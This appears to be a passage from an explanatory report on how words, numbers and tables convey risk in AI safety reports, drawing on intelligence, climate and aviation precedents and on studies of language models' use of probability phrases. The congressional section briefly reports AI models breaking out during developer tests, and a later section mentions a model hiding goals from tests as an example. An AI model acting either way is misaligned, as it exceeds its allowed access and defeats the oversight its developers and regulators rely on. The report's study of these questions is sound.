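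None of these studies shows that expertise in one field helps people interpret another field's phrases, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. The American weather forecasters described earlier had an official definition of "chance" for rain but did not use it for medical forecasts. Dutch statisticians disagreed about everyday phrases roughly as much as other people did. Experts may share a convention within their field, as surgeons largely do about "rare", but an outsider won't know it. A banking regulator who moves to AI might even be at a disadvantage if she assumes that the words mean what they meant in her last job.

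### A congressman questions an assurance

An official can ask a developer what its wording means instead of guessing. Representative Greg Casar led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August 2026 about the three break-ins by its models that the company had disclosed in July. The company replied on 24 August. On 2 September Casar (2026) wrote again, complaining that the reply had not fully answered most of his questions.

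Many readers would take a report of three incidents in 141,006 test runs to mean that there had been only three. Casar asked whether that was so, and which period, models and kinds of test the runs covered. The later discovery of the fourth incident showed that these were the right questions. That incident dated from January, so the company had also been wrong to date the earliest one to April.

Casar also challenged Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its released products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs. The assurance has no hedge for readers to misinterpret, but they have to take it on trust.

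Casar asked what the search had covered, what evidence outsiders could examine, and what Anthropic still did not know about each incident. He did not ask for a probability or for the definition of a word. An executive without technical training could ask the same questions about any safety report. But Casar was responding to a known failure in an adversarial exchange, and an executive reading a reassuring summary from her own staff has less reason to be suspicious. Casar could also ask about the 141,006 runs because Anthropic had disclosed the number. If the company had written only that "an extensive review" found three incidents, the gap in its search would have been harder to spot.

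### From "30%" to "quite enthusiastic"

An executive can interpret a qualification only if it reaches her. In two well-documented American disasters, specialists' serious doubts reached the people at the top only in weakened form or not at all.

In January 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed forces, evaluated a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles near the town of Trinidad and overthrow Fidel Castro. Brigadier General David Gray, who led the evaluation, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that his team had put the chance of success at about 30% (*Bay of Pigs*, 1979). The Chiefs left that figure out of their 3 February memorandum to the defence secretary and wrote instead that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" (published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*). Gray said he had expected readers to understand this as "not too good".

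Five days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Kennedy in another memorandum that the Defense Department and the CIA felt "quite enthusiastic" about the invasion. Bundy was summarising the mood of two departments rather than translating Gray's phrase, and the CIA had always been keener than the military. But nothing in his sentence would have led Kennedy to suspect that military planners expected the operation to fail, with odds of about 7 to 3 against it.

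The Chiefs had also written that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable uprising in Cuba or on substantial further forces, neither of which the plan could guarantee. Their assessment was of a landing at Trinidad, but in March the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, which the Chiefs considered the best of the new alternatives but less likely to succeed than the original. Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days of the landing in April. One misunderstood word therefore does not fully explain the failure. An official who remembered only "a fair chance" would have had the wrong probability, and would also have missed that the estimate was for a different landing site and that success depended on an uprising or more forces.

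### The *Columbia* briefing

On 16 January 2003, shortly after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers had to judge whether the damage was dangerous while the shuttle was in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, describes what happened to their analysis.

The engineers estimated the damage with a program based on tests with much smaller debris. They titled one slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which suggests that the program was likely to overestimate the damage. At the bottom of the slide, in the lowest level of a nested list, they noted that the actual conditions were "significantly outside" the test data. The tests had used pieces of 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times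 as large. Nobody knew whether the program worked for debris that big, so the note undermined the title.

On 24 January the engineers briefed Don McCormack, a NASA manager, who gave a spoken summary to the team in charge of the mission. He said the analysis was incomplete and there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. He added that nobody had yet seen a threat to the safety of the flight. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, repeated the conclusion as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission". *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

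| Stage | What happened to the doubt |
|---|---|
| Engineers' analysis | The foam was 640 times as large as the debris in the tests |
| Slide | The comparison appeared at the bottom, under a reassuring title |
| McCormack's summary | He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but gave no figure for it |
| Ham's restatement | None remained |

The message changed without anyone in this chain having to lie. McCormack did mention the uncertainty, and "we have not seen a problem yet" was true, but Ham turned it into a statement that there was no problem.

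The wording was only part of the failure. The Board also criticised NASA's culture, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing, which could have settled the question better than any slide. The engineers had not concluded that the shuttle was in danger. Investigators reconstruct briefings only after disasters, so these two cases cannot show how often summaries omit a qualification that turns out not to matter.

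A safety case for an AI system goes through similar stages, from testers to authors, reviewers and a one-page summary. If a qualification has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of surviving each of three summaries, its chance of surviving all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An executive can easily check for lost qualifications by asking the testers directly what worries them most.

Careful writers drop qualifications even when they are under no time pressure. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, say Doupnik and Richter showed that German accountants took probability terms to mean significantly lower values than Americans did. That was true of seven of the 16 terms. Another seven showed no significant difference, and the German accountants gave higher values to the other two. One of those two was "remote", which matters more than most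 terms to someone reading about small risks.

### How language models read the phrases

An official who has to read a report of nearly 200 pages may ask a language model to summarise it. The model then interprets the developer's phrases and chooses its own.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers gave each model 11 phrases ten times, asked for a number from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with the averages for people that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other phrases, they tended to give higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

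If a model assigns "unlikely" a higher probability than people do, it may also use the word for higher risks. A reader who sees "unlikely" in the model's summary would then think the risk was lower than the model's estimate. The researchers draw this conclusion, but they tested the phrases without context. It is therefore unclear how large the effect would be in a real summary.

Their abstract reports a "systematic upward bias" specifically for negative phrases such as "unlikely" and "improbable". But the models gave higher numbers than people for positive phrases too, and the additional shift for negative ones averaged only about two percentage points. That shift was not statistically significant when the models had to explain their answers. An official who read only the abstract would not see that the researchers later call the difference "suggestive rather than established".

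The same study also tested whether each model used phrases consistently. Researchers gave the model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 percentage points of the original on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were within 15. Four models missed by more than 25 points, worse than if they had answered "50" every time. These were all small models, but an organisation might choose a small model to run on its own computers so that a confidential report stays private. Even an average error of 4.5 points is large for a risk of 1%.

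Models' own beliefs can also affect how they interpret someone else's words. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 people and ten models sentences in which a named person considered something "likely", "possible" and so on, and asked them to estimate how probable that person thought it was. When nobody could know whether the statement was true, seven of the models matched the most common human answers better than an individual person typically did.

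The models did worse with trivia that they could check against their own knowledge. The six best models gave numbers about 7 points higher on average when the statement was true than when it was false, even though the speaker used the same phrase. For "possible", the gap was almost 50 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

Belem and colleagues illustrate the problem with two headlines that ChatGPT wrote in June 2024, both from short texts in which scientists considered a claim "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change. For the false claim that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Neither headline reports what the scientists in the text believed, though a reader may welcome the second change. A model could likewise weaken or strengthen a developer's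 warning about AI catastrophe, depending on whether it treats catastrophe as far-fetched or imminent. The models tested are now old, and nobody appears to have run this test on safety reports.

Someone who asks a model about a report also has to interpret the model's own expressions of confidence. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* examines whether such phrases predict when a model is right. Researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer questions in several subjects and say in words how sure they were. The researchers then converted the words to numbers using a table based on people's interpretations of 115 phrases. In seven of eight combinations of model and subject, more confident phrases tended to go with correct answers. The exception was GPT-4o on school-level mathematics, where its phrases were a worse guide than chance. "Almost certainly" from a chatbot may therefore be less informative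 to an official than the same words from a careful colleague.

### Whether their summaries keep the qualifications

The most direct evidence on summaries comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). Researchers compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original scientific texts to find conclusions broader than the studies justified. A summary can overgeneralise in this way when it omits details that limit the scope of a finding. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were much more likely than human-written ones to contain broad generalisations (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

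The abstract describes this odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, and the two are close only for rare events. If 20% (an invented figure) of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, the odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 would give odds of about 1.21, or a probability of 55%. The models would then overgeneralise a little under three times as often as people, which is still a large difference.

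Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so later progress has not necessarily solved the problem. But all of the models date from early 2025 or before, and the finding may not hold for current ones. The texts were also scientific papers rather than safety reports. A comparable error with a safety report would be to turn "the model did not help novices in our tests of known pathogens" into "the model does not help people make biological weapons". An official who reads only the second sentence can't know that the result was limited to novices, known pathogens and the developer's own tests.

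The researchers suggest lowering a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, and testing models for this kind of error before relying on them. An official can also ask the model to quote the original sentence behind each conclusion and any limitations stated for it, then check the quotes against the report. That doesn't show her what the model has left out, so she would still need to read the report's section on limitations.

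## Does publishing a table of definitions solve the problem?

A developer could publish a lexicon, a table that assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase, to try to stop readers from guessing. Intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already have lexicons. In experiments, giving readers access to a table has made little difference to how they interpret the phrases. Printing the numbers next to each phrase has helped much more.

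The idea goes back to an American intelligence estimate of March 1951, which called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of the CIA office that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

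Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. The lowest answer was odds of 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. They had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on how likely the attack was, and Kent wondered whether they had done the same in their previous 28 estimates. A companion survey by the CIA found that the confusion persisted, with only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy staff agreeing to within 10 percentage points on what "serious possibility" meant.

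Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first drew up a list of 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that their evidence could never justify such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five levels:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
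- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it.

Some colleagues pinned the chart to their walls, and others laughed at it. Kent called his most determined opponents "poets" because they thought writing about uncertain matters could convey only a general impression. He admitted they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the words. He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. Writers kept adding synonyms, and nobody could tell the head of the CIA that his handwritten revision broke the rules.

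On Kent's chart, "probable" meant about 75%, and "we believe" was an accepted synonym. AI developers often introduce their conclusions about risk with "we believe", and they presumably don't mean that there is a one in four chance they are wrong.

### Three official tables

American analysts now follow the definitions in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that also requires them to state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Climate scientists use the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

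| Phrase | US intelligence | UK intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | – | – | 0–1% |
| Remote, remote chance | 1–5% | Above 0 to about 5% | – |
| Very or highly unlikely | 5–20% | About 10–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | About 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility | – | About 40% to just under 50% | – |
| Roughly even chance, about as likely as not | 45–55% | – | 33–66% |
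| Likely | 55–80% | About 55–75% | 66–100% |
| Very or highly likely | 80–95% | About 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Almost or nearly certain | 95–99% | About 95% to just under 100% | – |
| Virtually certain | – | – | 99–100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. A chance of exactly 50% falls into one of the gaps in the British table. The American table has no term for anything below 1%.

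The climate panel's ranges overlap, so a 0.5% chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". The panel defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66%. But a reader who knows that "very likely" starts at 90% could reasonably assume that "likely" stops there, since the panel would otherwise have used the stronger phrase.

None of the three tables fits the way people have used these words in AI. METR suggested "very unlikely" for a chance below 1%, which is outside the American and British ranges for that phrase. In American intelligence, "nearly certain" is one of the official terms for 95–99%. An official with that background who read that safeguards were "nearly certain" to hold would allow for a 1–5% chance of failure, even if the developer had never seen the table.

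### Readers who had the climate table

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people to read sentences from the climate panel's 2007 report and put a number on each probability phrase. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had access to the panel's guidelines. The participants were students and others at one university, but the team found the same result in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans.

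In 2014, Budescu, Por and colleagues published a larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, which tested 25 samples of laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Budescu's (2016) summary for the panel, readers in every sample took the statements to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than intended. Fordham University reported that most people read "very likely", which officially means more than 90%, as around 70%. "Very unlikely" officially means less than 10%, but the public's average reading was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

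That average is far above the 10% or so that people usually take "very unlikely" to mean. The wording of the sentences may partly explain the difference. In one, the panel called it "very unlikely" that climate changes over at least seven centuries were due to natural variability within the climate system alone. Some readers probably lost track of what was unlikely, and others may have given their own opinion of the claim. Sentences in AI safety reports can be just as hard to follow, for example when a developer calls it "very unlikely" that a model could hide goals from tests designed to find them.

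If officials read AI reports in the same way, they will usually err on the side of caution. But an official who reads every small risk as a large one cannot tell which risks deserve her attention.

The climate panel's authors disagreed about whether this mattered. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Shreekant Gupta, who wanted the panel to consider the findings carefully. Another author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and raised no serious objection. But people who misread a phrase without realising it have no reason to object, so the lack of serious objections is poor evidence that the policymakers understood.

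The panel had already revised its guidance in 2010, partly in response to the first study, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*. Under the new guidance, authors should give a probability range, such as 90–95%, instead of the defined phrases when they have enough information. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the panel has not updated the framework since then, despite criticism that its authors apply it inconsistently.

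### Tables built from readers' own judgements

If readers won't adopt a table's definitions, the table can be based on the meanings they already use. Ho and colleagues used answers from more than 300 Americans in the 2014 study to build two new lexicons for four phrases. One method used only each person's best estimate. The other used membership functions, which also account for the range of probabilities a person accepts. Both methods set the boundary between two phrases at the point where people switch from preferring one to the other.

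| Phrase | Climate panel | Built from membership functions |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% |

They then checked the lexicons against the answers of British and Australian participants. The consistency rate is the share of readers whose best estimate for a phrase falls inside the range the lexicon gives it. The climate panel's table had a rate of 27% in Britain and 25% in Australia, although these readers had access to the table. The lexicons built from American readers had rates of 41% to 50%, depending on the country and the method.

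This is a clear improvement, but even the best result leaves half of the readers outside the intended range. The new table also has no phrase for the middle of the scale, so "likely" stretches down to 40%, and a developer could call its safeguards "likely" to hold when it thought they would probably fail. None of the participants saw the new lexicons, so the experiment measured how well the ranges matched what readers already thought, not whether a report using the lexicons would be easier to understand.

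The second study involved intelligence analysts, who are closer to the readers of AI safety reports. Ho and colleagues built lexicons from the judgements of 34 Canadian analysts and tested them on 27 British ones. The lexicon based on membership functions had an average consistency rate of 79%, compared with 58% for the simpler one based on best estimates, 53% for the official American table and 56% for the British one then in use. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgements were closer to the American table than to the British one.

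The new lexicons outperformed the American table most clearly on the extreme phrases and the British table most clearly on the middle ones. On average, the Canadian analysts thought the extreme phrase "remote chance" best fitted a probability of 23%, and the British analysts gave 17%. The official definitions were 1–5% in the United States and less than 10% in Britain. The Canadians' average for "remote chance" was even slightly higher than their average for "very unlikely", so Ho and colleagues treated the two as synonyms.

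These averages are probably higher than what a typical analyst thought. The standard deviation of the Canadian answers was 31 points, which is larger than the average. Roughly five analysts who misunderstood the task could have produced this result. If they, as 15% of the group, had chosen 95% and everyone else had chosen 10%, the average would have been about 23% and the standard deviation about 30 points.

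The Canadian analysts also rated only multiples of 10%, so they could not pick any figure between 1% and 5%, the American definition of "remote". If the British analysts had the same choices, that definition had little chance of matching their answers, and the test's design explains part of its low score. When Ho and colleagues dropped the most extreme phrases, the American table did about as well as the new ones, but those are the phrases a safety report needs most.

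### Why numbers beside the phrase work better

A table of definitions helps only if the reader notices that a phrase has a special meaning, finds the table and remembers the range when she returns to the sentence. Most people don't get past the first step. In the 2014 climate study, participants opened the link to the table only one time in eight. "Unlikely" is an ordinary word, and a reader who thinks she knows it won't look it up.

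*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of presenting the American intelligence definitions. The 924 participants were members of the public, about half of them Australian, who had signed up to hear about a research project. Each read eight sentences from real intelligence reports and gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of what the writer meant by "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

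The main measure was how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share the 10 percentage points from 5% to 15% and together span the 19 from 1% to 20%, so the overlap is 10 ÷ 19, or about 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
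|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Brackets doubled the overlap, while the link and the hover box added only seven or eight points. Fewer than half of the participants who could open the table did so, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. Even among those who opened it, the overlap was only 44%. A developer that defines its terms in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to interpret the summary without consulting the definitions.

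The earlier climate experiments had similar results. In the 2012 study, 21% of readers' best estimates fell inside the panel's ranges when they saw only the words, 19% when they had the table and 30% when the numbers were in brackets in the text. In the 2014 study, the rates were 27% with the table and 40% with the numbers in the text. Adding the numbers in brackets helped most with the most extreme phrases, doubling the share of correct readings.

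Wintle and colleagues found much higher rates. Even without definitions, 59% of their participants' best estimates matched the American table, nearly three times the rate for the climate table in 2012. The subject may have made a difference, since many people have firm opinions about climate change. But the American ranges are also closer to ordinary usage and don't overlap. Whoever writes a table can therefore avoid some of the confusion by choosing ranges like these and stating both ends of each one. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's readings were less biased towards the middle when they saw "0–33%" than when they saw "<33%".

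The success of brackets is less impressive than it looks, because a participant who sees "very unlikely (05–20%)" and is asked what the authors mean can copy the figures. Surprisingly, 18% of best estimates still fell outside the range. The experiment did not test whether people remembered the numbers later or made better decisions with them.

Still, readers are better off copying the right number than guessing a wrong one, and putting the number in brackets has a practical advantage that the experiments did not measure. When somebody copies a sentence from a report into a one-page summary, a number in the sentence is likely to go with it, but a definition in an appendix is not. Kent's colleagues worried that some speculative tables of figures would become separated from the warnings about them, so they overprinted each table in red with an instruction not to use it without the warnings.

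Ho and colleagues also recommend making the number in brackets more precise than the definition when the evidence is good. If "very likely" is defined as more than 85%, a writer who knows more can put "very likely (90–95%)". The phrase may no longer be needed once the number is there.

Writers often resist putting numbers in their sentences because they fear sounding too scientific. One Canadian intelligence unit used numbers from 2004 to 2011, in phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that, according to the unit's head, the analysts objected at first but grew used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgements as a result.

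### Writers who ignore the table

A lexicon also fails if report writers don't use it. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts express uncertainty in many different ways, never use some of the phrases in their official lexicons, and may use others to mean something different from the official definitions. Kesselman (2008) found little consistency in how American intelligence estimates expressed likelihood over 58 years. The most common word for it was "will", which leaves no room for doubt.

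In The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst claims that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official framework. The analyst says this is because the table requires distinctions that analysts can't make, and proposes four levels instead of seven. This is one person's recollection, but it matches Kent's reasons for abandoning his first chart. Fewer levels would be easier for writers to apply, but would give readers even less information about small risks.

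A lexicon can be useful to writers even if no reader looks at it. Kent's board would have found it harder to approve "serious possibility" if its members had first had to choose between 30% and 75%. An AI safety team that had to pick a range for "very unlikely" would find out before publication whether its members agreed on what the phrase meant. It could also check later how often events it had called "very unlikely" happened.

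### Standard terms for AI safety

AI safety researchers have circulated a proposal to adopt the climate panel's terms, especially in writing for the public. Its supporters point out that climate science is also controversial and technical, and that much of the disagreement about both subjects comes from honest confusion. The panel has used and refined its defined terms since the 1990s. Adopting them would be simpler than inventing new ones, and using the same terms would help researchers notice when a colleague made a surprising claim.

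Supporters also prefer the panel's overlapping ranges, because a researcher is more likely to want to say that something has at least a 66% chance than that its chance is between 56% and 70%. Such ranges suit safety claims well, because an official mainly wants to know how high the risk could be. If "very unlikely" means 0–10%, a developer who uses the term commits to an upper limit without claiming to know the exact figure.

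One objection raised in the discussion was that writers could put the number in brackets instead of using a shared table, which would also show readers that the author had a particular number in mind. The main supporter agreed that this was often better, and that giving only the numbers was better still in most cases, but the proposal was meant for sentences in which authors would use words anyway. Another suggestion was the British yardstick, which many UK officials already know and whose ranges don't overlap, although it makes fewer distinctions at the extremes. A third was a list Kesselman drew up for American intelligence, with ranges of roughly equal size.

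The experiments give a stronger reason for doubt, because laypeople misread the climate panel's terms badly even when they had the table. Thirty years of use have made the terms familiar to climate scientists, but not to the public. The American table would be a better starting point for executives and officials, since its ranges are closer to what people already think the words mean.

A worldwide standard in English would also lose some of its meaning in translation. *Lost in translation?*, which compares how British and Chinese readers interpreted the climate panel's phrases, reports that the Chinese readers' interpretations varied more and were much further from the official meanings.

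### The missing bottom of the scale

Supporters of the climate panel's terms acknowledged that AI safety sometimes involves probabilities too extreme for any of those terms to express, and suggested using numbers instead. Probabilities that extreme may be typical in safety cases about catastrophes.

A lexicon built from readers' judgements makes this problem worse. Ho and colleagues derived one from American readers, and its lowest phrase, "very unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 15%. The top of that range is 1.5 million times Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million per year. A developer could correctly use "very unlikely" for a system that met the limit or for one that was far too dangerous to release.

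The studies of surgeons and patients suggest that people have no agreed words for very small risks, so more surveys of ordinary usage won't give the lexicon definitions for them. Somebody would have to invent the definitions and teach them to readers, as aviation regulators did for "extremely improbable". That is feasible for a few hundred officials who read safety reports regularly, but not for a board member who reads one a year, so she would need the number in the sentence.

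Governments already have to consider risks too unlikely for their own tables to distinguish. According to a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, Britain generally includes a risk in its national security risk assessment only if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. On the British yardstick, "remote chance" covers both that probability and one 5,000 times as large.

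Wide ranges are also hard to combine. Suppose a safety case covers four independent routes to a catastrophe and calls each one "very unlikely". If that phrase can mean up to 15%, the chance that at least one happens could be as high as 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. An executive who read "very unlikely" four times would hardly expect the overall chance to be close to even.

None of the tables specifies a period, either. A 4% annual chance of a serious incident is "remote" in the American intelligence table. If the chance stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of at least one incident in ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, which is "unlikely" in the same table. A developer can make the same danger sound smaller by choosing a shorter period, unless it has to write the period beside the number, as in "very unlikely (less than 1 in 10,000 per year)".

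Sometimes a developer has no basis for estimating a probability. The climate panel tells its authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know, and Kent reserved "possible" for the same situation. A lexicon for AI safety would need a similar entry, perhaps "we cannot estimate this", with an explanation of what evidence is missing. Otherwise a team that had to choose a phrase from the table might pick "very unlikely" for a risk it had never measured.

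## Should a summary for decision-makers use words, numbers or pictures?

If readers understand a phrase much better with its number beside it, a developer might as well drop the phrase and keep the number. Most of the evidence supports doing that for the probability of harm. A few plain sentences will usually describe how good the evidence is, or what could be wrong with it, better than a number. Diagrams might also help, but nobody appears to have tested the ones researchers have proposed for AI safety cases.

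### The case for numbers

People who write about uncertain events mostly prefer words, and people who read about them mostly prefer numbers, according to Dhami and Mandel. In 10 of the 12 patient samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most participants wanted numbers, alone or with words. Doctors' preference for words weakens when they describe severe side effects, so some writers also move towards numbers when more is at stake.

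People may like a format without understanding it better, but Dhami and Mandel also found that numbers have practical advantages. Numbers can describe rare events, for which ordinary language has no agreed words. People are also better at combining numbers than words. They tend to average two forecasts given as percentages, but when the forecasts are in words, they tend to count each one as further evidence and reach a more extreme estimate. A board that hears two reviewers call a risk "unlikely" might therefore conclude that it is very unlikely, even if both reviewers relied on the same tests. If each had said 20%, the board would probably have stayed near 20%.

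A number might also have helped President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs landing. *Value of Precision*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, reports that he took "a fair chance" to mean that the odds were favourable.

Writers also have a self-serving reason to prefer words. Dhami and Mandel report that when an improbable event does not happen, people find a forecaster who used a negative phrase such as "unlikely" more credible than one who gave a low percentage. When the event does happen, a forecaster who said "unlikely" loses more credibility than one who said "20%". A developer that expects nothing to go wrong will therefore look better if it writes "very unlikely" than if it gives a low percentage, as long as its expectation is correct.

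Dhami and Mandel conclude that readers who are bad at maths can probably benefit from precise numbers. Some writers avoid numbers because they think these readers need words, but the same readers also have more trouble than others telling one probability phrase from another.

### Do numbers make people too confident?

A common objection to numbers is that a precise figure makes a guess look like a measurement. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical thresholds in their cyber template partly for this reason, and intelligence agencies have long shared this worry. A 2007 US intelligence estimate said that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

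Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this objection on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers around the rank of colonel. The officials read about fictional decisions, such as whether to raid a compound in Syria where intelligence analysts thought terrorists were holding hostages. Some read the probabilities in words and others in percentages. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and for waiting for more information. If percentages create an illusion of rigour, they should make people keener to act and less willing to wait.

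In one group, 199 officials read a version of the hostage story with middling odds, and they supported the raid less and waiting more when the odds were given as percentages. Average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. A second group, which read three different stories, also supported the middling version of the raid less when it had numbers, but the average difference across all the stories was 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

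The choice of numbers may explain some of this caution. The researchers turned "likely" into 65%, "very likely" into 80% and "unlikely" into 35%, but people on average take those phrases to mean about 72%, 84% and 18%. An official who read percentages saw a 35% chance of hurting civilians, while one who read "unlikely" probably imagined about half that. The chance of finding the hostages and getting them out alive was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, in the numerical version, and about 60% if the words are read in their ordinary sense. The percentages may have given the estimates some false authority, with the worse odds masking its effect. Still, the experiment doesn't support the claim that percentages push officials into taking risks.

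The people who produce the numbers are more of a concern. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked officials to judge the chances that statements about foreign affairs were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some chose from seven phrases and others gave percentages. The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

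Officials who gave percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used phrases. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used phrases. The worst performers accounted for most of the gap in scores. Among officials with better-than-average scores, the format made no significant difference. Dhami and Mandel say that what appears to be the same study found no overconfidence in decisions, which is true of the officials who read the numbers but not of those who produced them.

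Training may fix much of this. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. A developer that wants to publish a percentage could train several assessors and have them make separate estimates, instead of using the report writer's own figure.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

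Developers may also fear that readers will trust them less if they publish a range. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some participants read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

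The table pools the four online experiments. It shows how much each format changed trust compared with giving the figure alone, in standard deviations.

| | Numerical range | Sentence in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If 100 people stood in order from least to most trusting, a drop of 0.15 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to about 44th place, and a drop of 0.55 would move them to about 29th. The range slightly reduced trust in the number and barely reduced trust in its source. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an article about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" had no significant effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

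The comparison is only partly between numbers and words, because readers of the sentence had to guess how large the error might be. The figures also came from official statisticians and described the present or the past, and the unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate. An AI developer, by contrast, has a product to sell, and its highest estimate may be twenty times its lowest. A developer also shouldn't aim for as much trust as possible, because an official who learns that an estimate is shaky ought to rely on it less.

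Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the width of the range around a figure made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. When an article only called a figure "estimated", readers thought it no more uncertain than a figure without the word. A developer who reports a very wide range should therefore point out that it is wide.

### When nobody can justify a figure

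There may be no figure worth publishing for a frontier AI system. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to reach 95% confidence in a small fragment of the cyber case, and they suspect that the same methods could give a complete case a confidence close to zero. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the methods, that the figures are better for comparing options than for stating how much confidence a case deserves.

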